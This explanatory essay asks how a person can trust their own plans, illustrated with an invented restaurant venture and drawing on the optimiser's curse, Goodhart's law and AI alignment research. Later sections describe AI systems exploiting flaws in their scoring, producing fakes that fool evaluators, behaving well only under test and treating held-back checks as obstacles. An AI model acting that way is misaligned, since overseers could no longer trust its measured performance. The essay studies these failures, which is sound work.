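# Trusting your own plans: how a person can know that a plan they made is not working towards their ruin

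## What it would mean for a plan to work against its maker

Self-trust is reliance on one's own reasoning, present or future, without independent proof that it is sound. Anyone who acts on a plan does this, usually without noticing. Philosophers who study knowledge ask whether a person can have good grounds for self-trust. Researchers in decision theory and in agent foundations, the formal study of what it takes for anything to pursue goals sensibly, ask when an agent can rely on its own later decisions. Psychologists and neuroscientists study self-trust through people whose judgement has failed them.

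Planning involves two jobs. One part of thinking, the planner, proposes plans, and another, the evaluator, judges how good they are. For example, a driver going home on a Friday thinks of the ring road, remembers the traffic and drops the idea. In a person the two parts are not cleanly separate. A driver who hates queues may never think of the ring road at all, because a judgement has already shaped the list of options. Both parts also depend on the same memory, mood and night's sleep, so a fault in any of these can lead a person to make a bad plan and then approve it.

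In *Judgment*, one of his 1785 essays, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid compared using reasoning to prove that reason is trustworthy with settling whether a man is honest by asking him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* adds that the question is useless because the man will say yes whether or not he is honest.

A person's approval of their own plan is rarely worthless, but it can be much weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person with sound judgment approves 90 of every 100 good plans and 10 of every 100 ruinous ones. Their approval multiplies the odds that a plan is good by nine. Now suppose that half of all ruinous plans come from a fault that also impairs the person's judgment, so that the person approves 90 of every 100 of those. The person then approves 50 of every 100 ruinous plans overall, and approval multiplies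 the odds by only 1.8. The person judges as well as before when the fault is absent, but approval is weaker evidence because so many ruinous plans are made when the fault is present.

"Ruin" here means an outcome that the person would reject by the values they hold when making the plan, and from which they could not recover. A bad holiday is not ruin, because the person can recover from it. A life that the person would have found appalling when they made the plan still meets the first condition, even if they end up content with it.

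### Dana's restaurant

Dana, an invented example used throughout, has a salaried job and owns a house. After three weeks of unusual energy, she decides at two in the morning to leave the job, borrow 200,000 against the house to open a restaurant, and take stimulants to work double shifts.

We can't tell from that description whether the plan is a bad one. Some people who leave their jobs to open restaurants prosper. Dana's three weeks of energy might come from having found the right idea, or they might be a symptom. If the restaurant closes after a year and she goes back to salaried work, she has had an expensive failure. If she loses the house, has no income and cannot stop taking the stimulants, she is much closer to ruin in the sense above.

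### Four routes to ruin

Dana might simply make an honest error. She uses an out-of-date figure for the rent, and the restaurant never covers its costs. Nothing in her mind biased the figure in the plan's favor, and the same mistake could as easily have made the restaurant look worse than it was. The ordinary remedy is to check the figures.

A different problem arises if she considered dozens of ventures in those three weeks and chose the one that looked best. Each estimate contained some error. The top venture ranks first partly on merit and probably also because her error made it look better than it was. This selected error, which statisticians call the optimiser's curse, arises even if each estimate was fair when she made it, because choosing the highest estimate favours inflated ones.

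A person can also be persuaded by one of her own motives. Dana has many values, where a value means a lasting influence on what a person chooses and what they think about next. A keen gardener, for example, notices the forecast, thinks of frost and goes out to cover the beans, without first consulting a gardening score. Suppose one of Dana's strongest influences is a wish never to see her office again. That wish might make her think of the restaurant over and over, remembering the good reviews of similar places but staying vague about the loan repayments. She then approves the plan as secure enough for her family, when a full description would have led her to reject it.

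Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an extreme form of this in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing any agent that is part of the world it reasons about. They point out that an agent made of parts can have adversaries inside it as well as outside. In their toy design, one part of the agent forms beliefs, while another acts and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the believing part, it may find it easier to fool the believing part than to do well. Demski and Garrabrant call it not particularly realistic to treat the parts as separate agents with their own goals, and this caution applies even more to people, since a motive such as Dana's wish to leave her office does not make plans of its own. People disagree about whether human motives nonetheless produce something like the same result.

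The remaining way a plan can work against its maker is by changing the person who judges it, as Dana's stimulants could. She may assess the first month of double shifts accurately, but by the sixth, when she has to decide whether to continue, her wants may have changed. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard explains that he does not take up methamphetamine because he expects addiction would alter his motives until he no longer valued his health or his wife. He values both now, so by his present motives the choice has bad consequences, however his later self might feel. Dana can reason the same way about her stimulants if she sees the change coming.

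A plan can work against its maker by several of these routes at once. Dana could have misread the rent, picked the most flattering of many ideas because she was desperate to resign, and included a drug in the plan that will make the mistake harder to see.

### What "optimising for ruin" could mean

After a bad decision, people sometimes say that some part of them was working to destroy them. Demski and Garrabrant call a procedure optimisation if one can naturally interpret it as doing significant computational work to find something that scores highly by some measure. Taken literally, then, that part would have to rank plans by how ruinous they are and pick from the top. A person in despair may deliberately seek harm, but they know what the plan is for. Dana's plan looks good to her, and nothing in her case suggests a process that ranks ventures by how badly they would ruin her.

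A weaker reading fits better. A process can search hard for one thing and keep turning up another. In selected error, the search is for whatever looks best to Dana, and a plan can look best because it exploits a flaw in her judgement. A plan or thought that scores very highly with an evaluator because of such a flaw is called an adversarial input. When a motive makes a plan persuasive, the search is for a way out of the office, and the plans that survive are the ones her other values don't rule out. In both cases, ruin is a by-product of the search. These are the only two routes that resemble optimisation against the person. An out-of-date rent figure involves no search, and a drug can change what Dana wants without anything having selected it for that purpose.

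The two kinds of error need different remedies because they fall in different places. Selected errors fall at random, so Dana can roughly correct for them by marking down every estimate that looks unusually good. That correction works badly against a process that responds to the evaluator itself. Demski and Garrabrant consider a machine that behaves well only while it is being tested. They observe that its "error" can be "carefully placed to do the most damage", so good average performance under test is poor reassurance. The human version is milder. If the wish to resign shapes what Dana looks at, her mistakes will gather around the loan repayments, because those are the figures that would stop her from resigning, and a general markdown of ten per cent will not correct them.

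How much this endangers a real person depends on how hard they search for a plan. Dana compares a few ventures over a few weeks, while much of the alarming theory concerns agents that search every sequence of actions open to them for the one that would impress them most.

### What Dana could mean by "sure"

When Dana says at two in the morning that she is sure, she could be making at least three different claims. Much confusion about self-trust comes from mistaking one for another.

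She might mean that she can prove the plan is safe, but nobody can prove that about a restaurant. In *Thomas Reid on Induction and Hume's Skepticism*, an extract from the same set of essays, Reid held that proof is possible only for necessary truths, such as those of mathematics, and not for contingent truths, which merely happen to be so. Even where a proof exists, a person must trust their own faculties to follow it. Asking for proof of safety therefore sets a standard that no plan has ever met, including the plan of staying in the salaried job.

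Dana might instead mean that her confidence is high and well calibrated, so that about 80 per cent of the things she is 80 per cent sure of turn out to be true. If she has written down her forecasts for some years, she can check this by counting how many came true at each level of confidence. But her record comes mostly from ordinary weeks, so it is weak evidence about forecasts made after three weeks of unusual energy. She also cannot build up a long record of forecasts about ruin, because the first ruin tends to end the record. Good calibration would not settle the decision either, since someone who is rightly 95 per cent sure that a plan will not ruin them may still reasonably refuse a 5 per cent chance of ruin.

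Or she might mean only that it is reasonable for her to rely on her judgement, although she cannot prove it reliable. Most self-trust is of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two defences of it. Crispin Wright argues that people have an unearned entitlement to take some things for granted, since refusing would bring only "cognitive paralysis". William Alston argued that we have no alternative to our firmly established ways of forming beliefs, because any replacement would need defending just as much. The encyclopedia's objection seems right that these arguments show only that relying on our faculties is practical, and not that those faculties are accurate.

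This kind of reliance can also stop being justified. The same article gives the example of someone who has come to doubt their colour vision. The doubt undermines their beliefs about colours, and they cannot restore those beliefs by looking at more coloured things. Dana can ordinarily trust her judgement without having tested it, but three weeks of unusual energy, ending in a large decision in the small hours, give her a specific reason to doubt it. Her feeling of being sure comes from that same judgement.

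### Why a stable person may still be wrong

Dana can at least think about her own thinking. A reflective agent can do this and can also decide what to think about next. Someone who breaks off a quarrel at midnight because they argue badly when tired is being reflective in this sense, and so is someone who won't read gambling tips because they know that reading them leads them to gamble. These people can recognise that a line of thought is likely to mislead them and avoid it, which they couldn't do if they only ranked plans.

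Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, given the choice of how to modify itself or build a successor, it would choose only a version that thinks similarly in that respect. This takes more than approving of oneself. A flat-hunter who takes the first place that is good enough may be happy to go on deciding that way, but she would also agree to become a perfectionist if she expected a perfectionist to end up with a good enough flat. She is therefore not reflectively stable in how she decides. A man who keeps his promises, and would find it unacceptable to become someone who doesn't, is stable in that respect.

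A lack of such stability is a warning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski remarks that a decision theory which recommends switching to a different one is in some sense inconsistent. The same is true of a person whose way of deciding, applied to itself, recommends another. But a stable way of deciding can still be a bad one. Yudkowsky's example of a stable agent is a machine that cares only about the number of paperclips, and would therefore build only other machines that care about paperclips. Similarly, a miser who considers giving up his love of money will see that he would lose money by it, and so will decide not to change.

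In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) makes the general point that an agent can be like X or like X′, and either version would want to stay as it is. Both pass their own inspection, so we cannot use that inspection to tell which is better. The entry *reflective degree of freedom* contrasts such cases with failures of skill. A machine that improves itself can be expected to become better at poker or general relativity, because being bad at them hampers it whatever it wants. But wanting the wrong thing does not hamper it by its own standards. Likewise, the miser has reason to correct his arithmetic but not his miserliness. If Dana reflects on her values and finds that she fully endorses the restaurant, she has learned something about how those values fit together, but rather little about whether the rent is right or whether she ought to risk the house.

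### The order of the checks

Dana should first ask how she found the plan, because that determines how much she should lower her estimate of it. She should adjust differently for a single idea she has had for ten years than for the best of forty she has had since the start of the month. She should also ask whether she looked for reasons against the restaurant or only for reasons in favour.

The next question is whether Dana can use her own judgement, now or later, to check that her judgement is reliable. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) defends a qualified version of the view that trusting a questionable source about its own reliability is no less legitimate than trusting it about anything else. If he is right, any reason for Dana to distrust her verdict that she is thinking clearly is equally a reason to distrust her forecast of the takings.

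The stimulants raise the separate question of whether carrying out the plan would change the person who must later decide whether to continue. Dana has to answer this before she starts, while she can still judge by the values she would lose. She can then ask whether her mind is working properly tonight, which is partly a factual question. She knows how she has slept, how long the energy has lasted and what time it is, and she can consider these facts without deciding whether the restaurant is a good idea.

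The last kind of test is an outside check, whose errors are at least partly independent of the planner's own. Reid describes a mathematician who has carefully checked a new proof and found no flaw. He still worries that the thrill of discovery made him overlook a false step, so he gives the proof to a competent friend. If the friend approves, the mathematician rightly becomes more confident, and if not, he suspends judgement and rechecks the suspect part. Dana's lender, accountant and sister could check her plan in the same way.

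The questions are listed in the order they build on one another, but urgency may call for a different order. If Dana has the loan application open at two in the morning, she would do better to go to bed and call her sister the next day before working through the rest of the questions.

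## How choosing the best-looking plan selects for mistakes

Suppose Dana considered thirty ventures before choosing the restaurant, and misjudged each by a random amount, too low as often as too high. The optimiser's curse inflates her estimate for the restaurant by an amount that depends on how many ventures she compared and how inaccurate her estimates were.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler gave the curse its name in a 2006 paper. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that it occurs. Call the venture with the highest estimate the winner, and the one with the highest true value the best. Then

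winner's estimate − winner's true value ≥ winner's estimate − best's true value ≥ best's estimate − best's true value.

The first step holds because no venture is truly worth more than the best one, and the second because no venture has a higher estimate than the winner. The last quantity is the ordinary error on one particular venture, which averages zero. So the winner's error averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever Dana might pick the wrong venture.

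Smith and Winkler calculated how much the estimate for the best-looking option is too high, on average, when all the options are equally good and the errors follow a normal bell curve. They measured this in standard deviations, a measure of the typical size of an error. Ben-Haim reports that the average is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. The same calculation gives 2.04 for thirty options and 2.51 for a hundred. About one estimate in 44 is more than two standard deviations too high, so among thirty estimates there is an even chance of finding at least one that is.

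The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. If one venture is far better than the rest, it will probably be chosen on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the original paper, found that differences between the options reduce the overestimate less than they had first reported. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best 73 per cent of the time, but the overestimate is still 0.54, rather than the 0.22 given in the original paper. When the values are three standard deviations apart, the overestimate nearly vanishes.

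Choosing the best-looking option does not magnify errors that all the options share. If Dana overrates her stamina, every venture looks better by a similar amount, so the ranking hardly changes. The mistake still makes every venture look too good compared with her present job.

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is the over-optimistic estimate, not the choice. The top-ranked venture may well be the most sensible one to pick from the thirty. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the overestimate of the chosen option from regret, which is how far that option falls short of the truly best one. The overestimate matters for Dana because she is also comparing the restaurant with a salary she knows almost exactly, and an inflated estimate can make the restaurant look better than the salary when it is actually worse.

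The effect can be large in practice. In *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (2022), Vilkkumaa and Liesiö studied 5,610 highway contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014, usually to the lowest bidder. The winning bids totalled $24.88 billion and the final payments $27.65 billion. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attribute about 67 per cent of the overrun (49 to 82 per cent) to selection and 24 per cent (0 to 45 per cent) to a general tendency to bid too low. Both shares are uncertain, partly because the second rests on the 131 contracts with a single bidder. Rival firms also have reasons to bid low that don't apply to one person's ideas. When selection caused over half of the disappointment in the study's simulations, an ordinary regression on the chosen options alone made all of it look like general optimism. Dana could make the same mistake if she reviewed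 only the plans she had adopted.

### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have believed about such an option before estimating it. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the corrected value is

average + [true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)] × (estimate − average).

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between the options. It is one if the judging is perfect, so each estimate stays the same, and zero if the judging is pure noise, so every option gets the average.

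Suppose, with invented figures, that the ventures Dana thinks of would on average pay 10,000 a year less than her job. Their true values have a standard deviation of 10,000, and the errors in her estimates have a standard deviation of 20,000. The restaurant comes top, with an estimate of 35,000 a year more than her job, which is about what she could expect for the highest of thirty such estimates. Differences in true value account for 100 ÷ (100 + 400), or one fifth, of the variance in her estimates. The restaurant's estimate is 45,000 above the average, and a fifth of that is 9,000, so the corrected figure is 1,000 a year less than her job.

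The formula doesn't include the number of ideas, so a single idea with the same estimate, from the same pool and judged just as roughly, would need the same correction. The number does matter to someone who doesn't correct her estimates. Her estimate of one random idea is right on average, but her estimate of whichever of thirty ideas looks best is about 37,000 too high on average. An idea that Dana has had for ten years needs a smaller correction only if she has used the time to judge it more accurately.

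Shrinking can also change the ranking. Suppose Dana is also considering a small bakery that is for sale. She has seen its accounts, so her error is only 5,000, and she estimates that it would pay 5,000 more than her job. The fraction is now four fifths and the corrected figure is 2,000 above her salary, which is higher than the corrected figure for the restaurant. Without the correction, the options she knows least about have an advantage, because they have the largest errors. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give an example with ten options whose values vary widely and are easy to judge, and ten whose values are similar and very hard to judge. The best option is probably in the first group, but the highest estimate is much more likely to come from the second.

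The correction depends on accurate figures, and Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker is supposed to get them. If Dana believes her errors have a standard deviation of 10,000 instead of 20,000, the fraction rises to a half and the restaurant seems to pay 12,500 more than her job. If she gets the errors right but assumes that the average venture matches her salary, the restaurant seems to pay 7,000 more. Either mistake reverses the decision. After three weeks of unusual energy she may well make both, since she uses the same judgement to estimate her errors and the takings. A very wide search makes the problem worse, because it tends to find the options for which the prior is most wrong.

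### Rare disasters

Shrinkage deals with ordinary errors spread over all the options, but adversarial inputs are a different danger. Suppose one conceivable plan in 10,000 is ruinous but looks so good that Dana will always choose it if she considers it. If she considers ten random plans, the chance that at least one is of this kind is 0.1 per cent. For her thirty ideas the chance is 0.3 per cent, and for 10,000 plans it is 63 per cent.

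Going from ten options to 10,000 raises the average overestimate from normal errors only from 1.54 to 3.85 standard deviations, but it raises the chance of coming across the ruinous plan more than six-hundredfold. An evaluator that would be disastrous in a huge search can therefore be fairly safe in a small one. These figures assume that plans come to mind at random. If Dana's wish to leave her office steers her towards ideas that look good because of the same blind spot, thirty of them may carry as much risk as a much larger random search.

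Testing the evaluator on ordinary plans may not reveal the problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs of an AI system. Two are common, with true values of 0.9 and 0.6, and the evaluator ranks them correctly with scores of 0.62 and 0.48. The third turns up 2 per cent of the time and has a true value of 0.4, but an irrelevant feature lifts its score to 0.64. A random output has an average true value of about 0.74, but someone who always takes the highest-scoring output from a long enough list gets the third, with a true value of 0.4.

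### When large errors are not rare enough

Errors come in every size between everyday noise and the single disastrous plan, and much depends on how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. This question is central to recent work on Goodhart's law, which is named after the economist Charles Goodhart and holds that a measure becomes unreliable when people optimise it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a plan's score as its merit plus an error, and ask what happens to merit as a chooser demands higher scores.

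Suppose a plan's score is its merit plus an error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. If a plan scores ten, the most likely explanation is five of merit and five of error, because ten of either alone is far rarer than five of both. A very high score is therefore exaggerated but still a sign of merit. If the errors instead have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much less rare, the most likely explanation for a ten is a plan of ordinary merit with one enormous error.

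*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results for errors that are independent of merit. If the errors have thin enough tails and merit has no ceiling, the expected merit of plans above a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors have heavy tails and merit has sufficiently thinner ones, expected merit falls back to the average of all plans. With heavy tails, the largest error also grows faster as more plans are compared. By a formula in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026), going from ten options to 10,000 multiplies the typical largest error by about ten if errors follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 3, which is heavy-tailed. For normally distributed errors, the factor is two and a half.

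Ending up with an average plan is disappointing but not ruinous, unless the average plan is itself ruinous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a worse case, in which the worst plans have the heaviest-tailed errors. The expected merit of the chosen plan then falls without limit as the chooser demands higher scores, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of merit. Something similar could plausibly happen to Dana, because she could misjudge a plan that combines a mortgage, a lease and a drug by much more than she could misjudge a market stall that costs 500.

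El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when merit has a ceiling and errors follow a power law (a common heavy-tailed pattern), choosing a smaller share than the top 49 per cent can already do harm if score and merit correlate at 0.9. Choosing only the top 1 per cent safely would need a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are too pessimistic when merit also has heavy tails, because harm then starts only with much stricter selection. If merit has heavier tails than the errors, a very high score becomes an excellent guide. This could be the case for someone looking for the rare business that makes a fortune.

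Later work has qualified the rule that the damage comes from heavy-tailed errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of merit. In one example, where large errors go with low merit, selection drives merit to its minimum, and does so faster when the errors have a lighter tail. Even normally distributed errors are safe in the paper's analysis only if merit varies more than error, and Dana's figures don't meet that condition. By the paper's formula, if her errors and the ventures' merits had a correlation below −0.5, higher-scoring ventures would be worse on average. A strong wish to resign could produce such a correlation if it made her overrate the weakest ventures most.

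Simulations in *Whether or Where?* (2026) picked the best-looking of up to 512 options. When the evaluator's errors were normally distributed, adding options never made the result worse. When the errors were clearly heavy-tailed, the result improved and then declined. A more accurate evaluator delayed and softened this decline but did not remove it. For tails only slightly heavier than normal, theory also predicts a decline, but it lay beyond 512 options. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that picking the best of a limited number of ordinary samples avoids the severe form of the collapse if the tails still thin out faster than a power law. A person choosing among thirty ideas may therefore have too few options for the worst of these effects to occur.

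It would still be unwise for Dana to assume that her errors are normally distributed. In the Californian contracts the median overrun was about 4 per cent, but three projects overran by 218, 494 and 658 per cent. Plans that change the person judging them may be especially prone to very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation system whose users come to want more of whatever they have already seen, and rate it with a score that underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the score and true satisfaction correlate at 0.8, but the version with the best score has a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They do not consider such a simple model compelling evidence, but Dana's stimulants involve the same kind of feedback.

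### What the remedies cost

Dana could search less, stop at the first plan that is good enough, choose at random among good ordinary plans, or judge plans better. The table shows each option with her invented figures, again assuming that one plan in 10,000 is ruinous and always looks best. The middle column excludes the ruinous plan.

| Rule | Expected yearly result compared with her salary | Chance of choosing the ruinous plan |
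|---|---|---|
| Best of thirty | −900 | 0.3% |
| Best of ten | −3,100 | 0.1% |
| First idea that scores in the top fifth | −3,700 | 0.05% |
| Random choice from the top three of thirty | −2,500 | 0.1% |
| Best of thirty, with errors half as large | +4,400 | 0.3% |

Searching less costs Dana about 2,200 a year and lowers her risk by a fifth of a percentage point, so she might reasonably choose not to do it. The case for searching less is much stronger for someone weighing 10,000 options, because cutting back to 1,000 would cost only about 2,700 a year and lower the risk from 63 per cent to under 10. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, that an agent pursuing an imperfectly specified goal brings about catastrophe if it is capable enough, but can improve on the status quo if it is sufficiently limited.

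Taking the first acceptable option is called satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. It is safe only when the standard is modest. If one plan in five passes, the ruinous plan is one of 2,000 that pass. If only one in 1,000 passes, it is one of ten, and the satisficer is nearly as exposed as someone who insists on the best.

Ben-Haim proposes a version that also allows for noise. A person sets a minimum, then chooses the option that could absorb the largest error, relative to its usual error, before falling below that minimum. If Dana can live on 10,000 a year less than her salary, the restaurant clears the minimum by 45,000, or 2.25 times her usual error there. The bakery clears it by 15,000, which is three times her usual error, so by this rule she should choose the bakery. If she insists on at least matching her salary, the restaurant clears the minimum by 1.75 times her usual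 error and the bakery by only 1 times, so the higher minimum pushes her back towards the option she understands least.

Quantilisation, an idea from AI safety research, means drawing plans from an ordinary range, keeping a top-scoring fraction, and choosing one of those at random. If Dana keeps the top tenth, a kind of plan that makes up one in 10,000 of the ordinary range can make up at most one in 1,000 of the choices, however many plans she looks at. In the table, this gives the same protection as the best of ten while giving up less. But it is hard to know what counts as ordinary. Dana would have to draw on the ideas she has in normal weeks, because those of the past three weeks may contain an unusually large share of bad ones.

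Both rules give up some excellent plans, and quantilisation is especially likely to pass over unusual ones. A commenter on the online essay *Detect Goodhart and shut down* objects that we call a strange plan clever when we like how it turned out and an exploit when we don't, so anything that blocks exploits will also block clever plans. The essay's author replies that the two differ in whether the plan exploits a gap between the stated goal and the actual one. That seems right, but a person can use this difference only if she has information about the actual goal that she left out of the original score.

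The essay suggests setting aside some of the criteria, searching with the rest, and then testing the winner against those held back. Dana might choose among ventures by income and enjoyment, and only afterwards check how much sleep the winner allows and whether she could get out of the lease. If it fails, she has reason to doubt the whole ranking. If she merely adjusts the plan until it passes, she is optimising for the test, which then loses its value as a check.

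Better judgement is the only remedy in the table that leaves her better off than her salary would. Halving her errors improves the expected result as much as widening the search from thirty ideas to about 1,000. But reading accounts and visiting premises takes time, and good openings may close meanwhile. More accurate figures also don't protect her from the ruinous plan unless the closer look happens to expose its flaw. The held-back questions might expose it, but *Detect Goodhart and shut down* warns that a planner who knows a test is coming may treat it as an obstacle to get round. Dana always knows her own tests, so how far she can rely on them depends on whether anything in her thinking works to get past them.

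## Whether people search for flaws in their own judgement

In 2022, AI safety researchers began a long online argument over whether ordinary planners try to exploit flaws in their own judgement. They wanted to know how to design AI systems, but both sides drew on how people think, and much of what they wrote applies to a person making a plan.

Some argue that people who want something have no reason to fool themselves about it, so they avoid thoughts that seem likely to mislead them. Critics argue that any search for plans that look good is also a search for flaws in the planner's judgement, because those flaws can make bad plans look good.

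### Two children

The defenders' main example is a thought experiment about a boy who has been misbehaving at school. His mother wants him to work hard and behave well, and she can, unrealistically, choose what he cares about. She could make him want to do whatever she would rate as hard work and good behaviour, or make him want to work hard and behave well.

If she chooses her ratings, the boy has a mental model of his mother. He uses it to imagine the consequences of each plan he thinks of, gives one mark for work and another for behaviour, and picks the plan with the highest total. If she chooses hard work itself, the boy also predicts where each plan would lead, but he drops any plan in which he foresees being idle.

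At first the mark-seeking child and the hard-working child behave in the same way. Then the mark-seeking child gets better at predicting his mother. She has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realising it, would rate a plan slightly higher if it kept her son near the gym. So he works a little less and spends more time there. If he became far cleverer, he might discover that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees gives a mark of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. He would do it, because he only wants a high mark. The hard-working child would not draw the scribbles however clever he became, because drawing them gets no work done.

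The child who seeks marks doesn't need to deceive his mother, who may never see the blackboard. He exploits a flaw in the model he uses to judge his own plans.

The defenders limit this worry to mark-seekers, whose aim is to get a high rating, rather than everyone who rates their plans. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother, and picks the one that sounds most fun, is using ratings to have a good day. He would be a mark-seeker only if his whole aim in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun. One way to tell the difference is to imagine offering him the plan that, of all possible plans, he would rate highest. A mark-seeker would take it at once. A man who wanted a good day might be curious to see it, but he would have good reason not to carry it out, since a plan picked that way probably owes its rating to a flaw in his judgement.

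Dana is not a mark-seeker by this test. She wants a restaurant that makes money, and if a stranger offered her the most convincing business plan imaginable, she would want to know why it was so convincing. Most people who want to make a million would not settle for just believing they had made it.

### How values could keep a planner out of trouble

The defenders explain this by saying that a value influences what a person thinks about next, so it can affect a plan before the person has described it, let alone rated it.

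A speculative account of the hard-working child's morning illustrates this. Outside school he meets friends who are talking about a video game. He foresees that he will still be thinking about the game in maths and will learn less. Because he values hard work, this forecast holds his attention, and he traces the expected distraction back to the conversation. He asks one of the friends about problem three of the homework and starts walking. He notices only some discomfort and a wish for an excuse to leave. He never lists possible mornings to find the one with the highest rating.

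A person can judge a method of planning the same way they judge a plan, by asking what would happen if they used it. If the method is to imagine every possible plan and carry out whichever looks best, someone who knows their judgement has flaws can predict that the chosen plan would look best because of one of those flaws, and would bring little of what they want. They therefore reject the method, even without knowing which flaw would have misled them. A man who knows he is gullible can likewise refuse to meet salesmen without knowing which of them would cheat him. Dana could ask what would happen if she kept thinking up ventures at two in the morning until one seemed irresistible.

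If this is right, a person's judgement can be quite bad in some situations without doing much harm. The defenders imagine a man who is kind to his wife except at one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this while he is elsewhere, he can keep away from the house and try to change. But his better values protect her only if he holds them when he decides where to go. They would do little if he had never noticed the pattern or was already in the house.

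The defenders also say that values steer optimisation and are not its target. A fondness for sweets prompts someone to reach for the bag or go into the shop. It consists of many small promptings like these and need not include a score for every possible future, so there may be nothing for the person to maximise. Someone who tried to make the relevant brain cells fire as fast as possible would probably end up with a strange stimulus and no sweets. The promptings don't have to be perfect either, since a person whose mouth stopped watering at the word "sweets" would still like sweets.

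Critics point out that some scoring rules, like values, can tolerate small defects. A rule that compared each plan with a billion remembered patterns and averaged the results could lose a few patterns without harm. The objection to scoring therefore applies mainly to simple, fixed rules that must handle an enormous range of plans.

A design rule called the non-adversarial principle also supports the defenders. It says that nobody should run a process that works against them, even if they also run something to hold it back. A toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the bread would be badly designed even if the toast came out right. A planner who seeks high ratings from a careful judge has the same flaw, because half of the effort goes into fooling the judge and the other half into preventing that. A person who insisted on considering every possible plan would have to rate even the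 most seductive bad ones correctly. Not looking for them is easier and safer. If Dana keeps inventing stricter rules to stop herself approving ventures, she would do better to stop thinking up ventures.

### The case that every planner is an adversary

Critics answer that the search is dangerous whatever the planner wants. They describe a machine with one part that proposes actions, another that predicts the results and a third that scores them. Many systems that learn from reward have roughly this design. The machine simulates many sequences of actions and takes the one with the highest predicted score. If the scoring is flawed, some bad sequences get high scores, and a thorough search finds them for the same reason it finds good ones.

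New circumstances make this worse. Suppose engineers want the machine to make diamonds, but its scoring also counts certain other stones as diamonds. During training, they catch the fakes it can make from the materials there and correct the scoring. If they then move it somewhere with different materials, it can make new fakes that the earlier corrections may not cover. Similarly, Dana learned to judge work in an office, where treating a busy week as a productive one may have served her well. That habit could mislead her about a restaurant, which can be full every night and still lose money.

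Correcting each mistake may also leave the habit behind it unchanged. One critic imagines a machine that finds a new flaw in its scoring every 100 steps of training, and each flaw takes about 50 steps to correct. Until then, exploiting the flaw brings high scores, which strengthen the machine's tendency to try odd tricks. The correction stops that trick from scoring well but doesn't penalise the tendency. Similarly, a person who loses money on a quick scheme may learn to avoid that scheme but remain just as keen on other quick schemes.

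The defenders reply that a search can go in many directions, and that the critics have not shown why it would go towards the flaws. A machine rewarded for making diamonds has learned to think about geology and furnaces, and each success strengthens those habits. Thinking about how to trick its own scoring has not brought it similar success, so it has little reason to do it. This is a good reply to the charge of deliberate trickery, but it is weaker against flaws found by accident, because a strong planner compares many plans and can find a flaw without looking for one. A critic compares the flaws to 1,000 needles in a haystack. Careful habits of thought might remove all but five, but a thorough search could still find one of those.

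In the critics' most persuasive example, which involves no trickery, a machine that really cares about diamonds thinks of a way to save energy that leaves slight impurities in the stones. It runs so many factories that even a saving of 0.001 per cent matters, so it has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Further savings will raise the question again, and each time the machine could wrongly choose the answer that saves energy. The defenders think that a machine devoted to diamonds would see the danger. It might look for savings that don't raise the question, or accept 99.9 per cent purity only after finding a way to bind itself not to go lower.

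Dana has the same difficulty with the phrase "secure enough for her family". At first she might mean a year's expenses in the bank. The deposit on the lease takes some of that, so nine months seems enough, then six, and eventually she counts the unused part of an overdraft. Each change solves a real problem with the plan, and she never sets out to deceive herself. The defenders' remedy would work for her too, since she can write down what "secure" means before she starts adjusting the plan.

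### What the two sides conclude about AI

The defenders conclude that nobody should build an AI system that aims for high ratings of its plans, whether from a person, from people with AI assistance or from an imagined perfect judge. One defender was about 95 per cent confident that people will not train a rater that can withstand an AI system as capable as the rater, and about 90 per cent confident even if the rater is somewhat more capable. He was less worried about systems that choose among a few simple actions. The defenders would train more powerful systems by rewarding them for doing what the defenders want, hoping the systems come to want it directly.

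According to the critics, this only moves the difficulty into training. If the system holds a picture of diamonds in front of its camera and the trainers reward it by mistake, they may teach it to want pictures of diamonds. Similarly, the mother who tries to raise a hard-working child may get one who loves difficulty and keeps taking harder courses as their grades fall. To instil the right values, trainers have to judge behaviour accurately, and if they could do that, they would already have a rater that is hard to fool.

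The leading critic admitted that this argument is loose. Solving 80 per cent of the problem of judging might be enough to instil good values, while a rater might need to solve more than 99 per cent of it if the system being rated is optimised for high ratings. This possibility seems to be the defenders' best reason for preferring their own approach.

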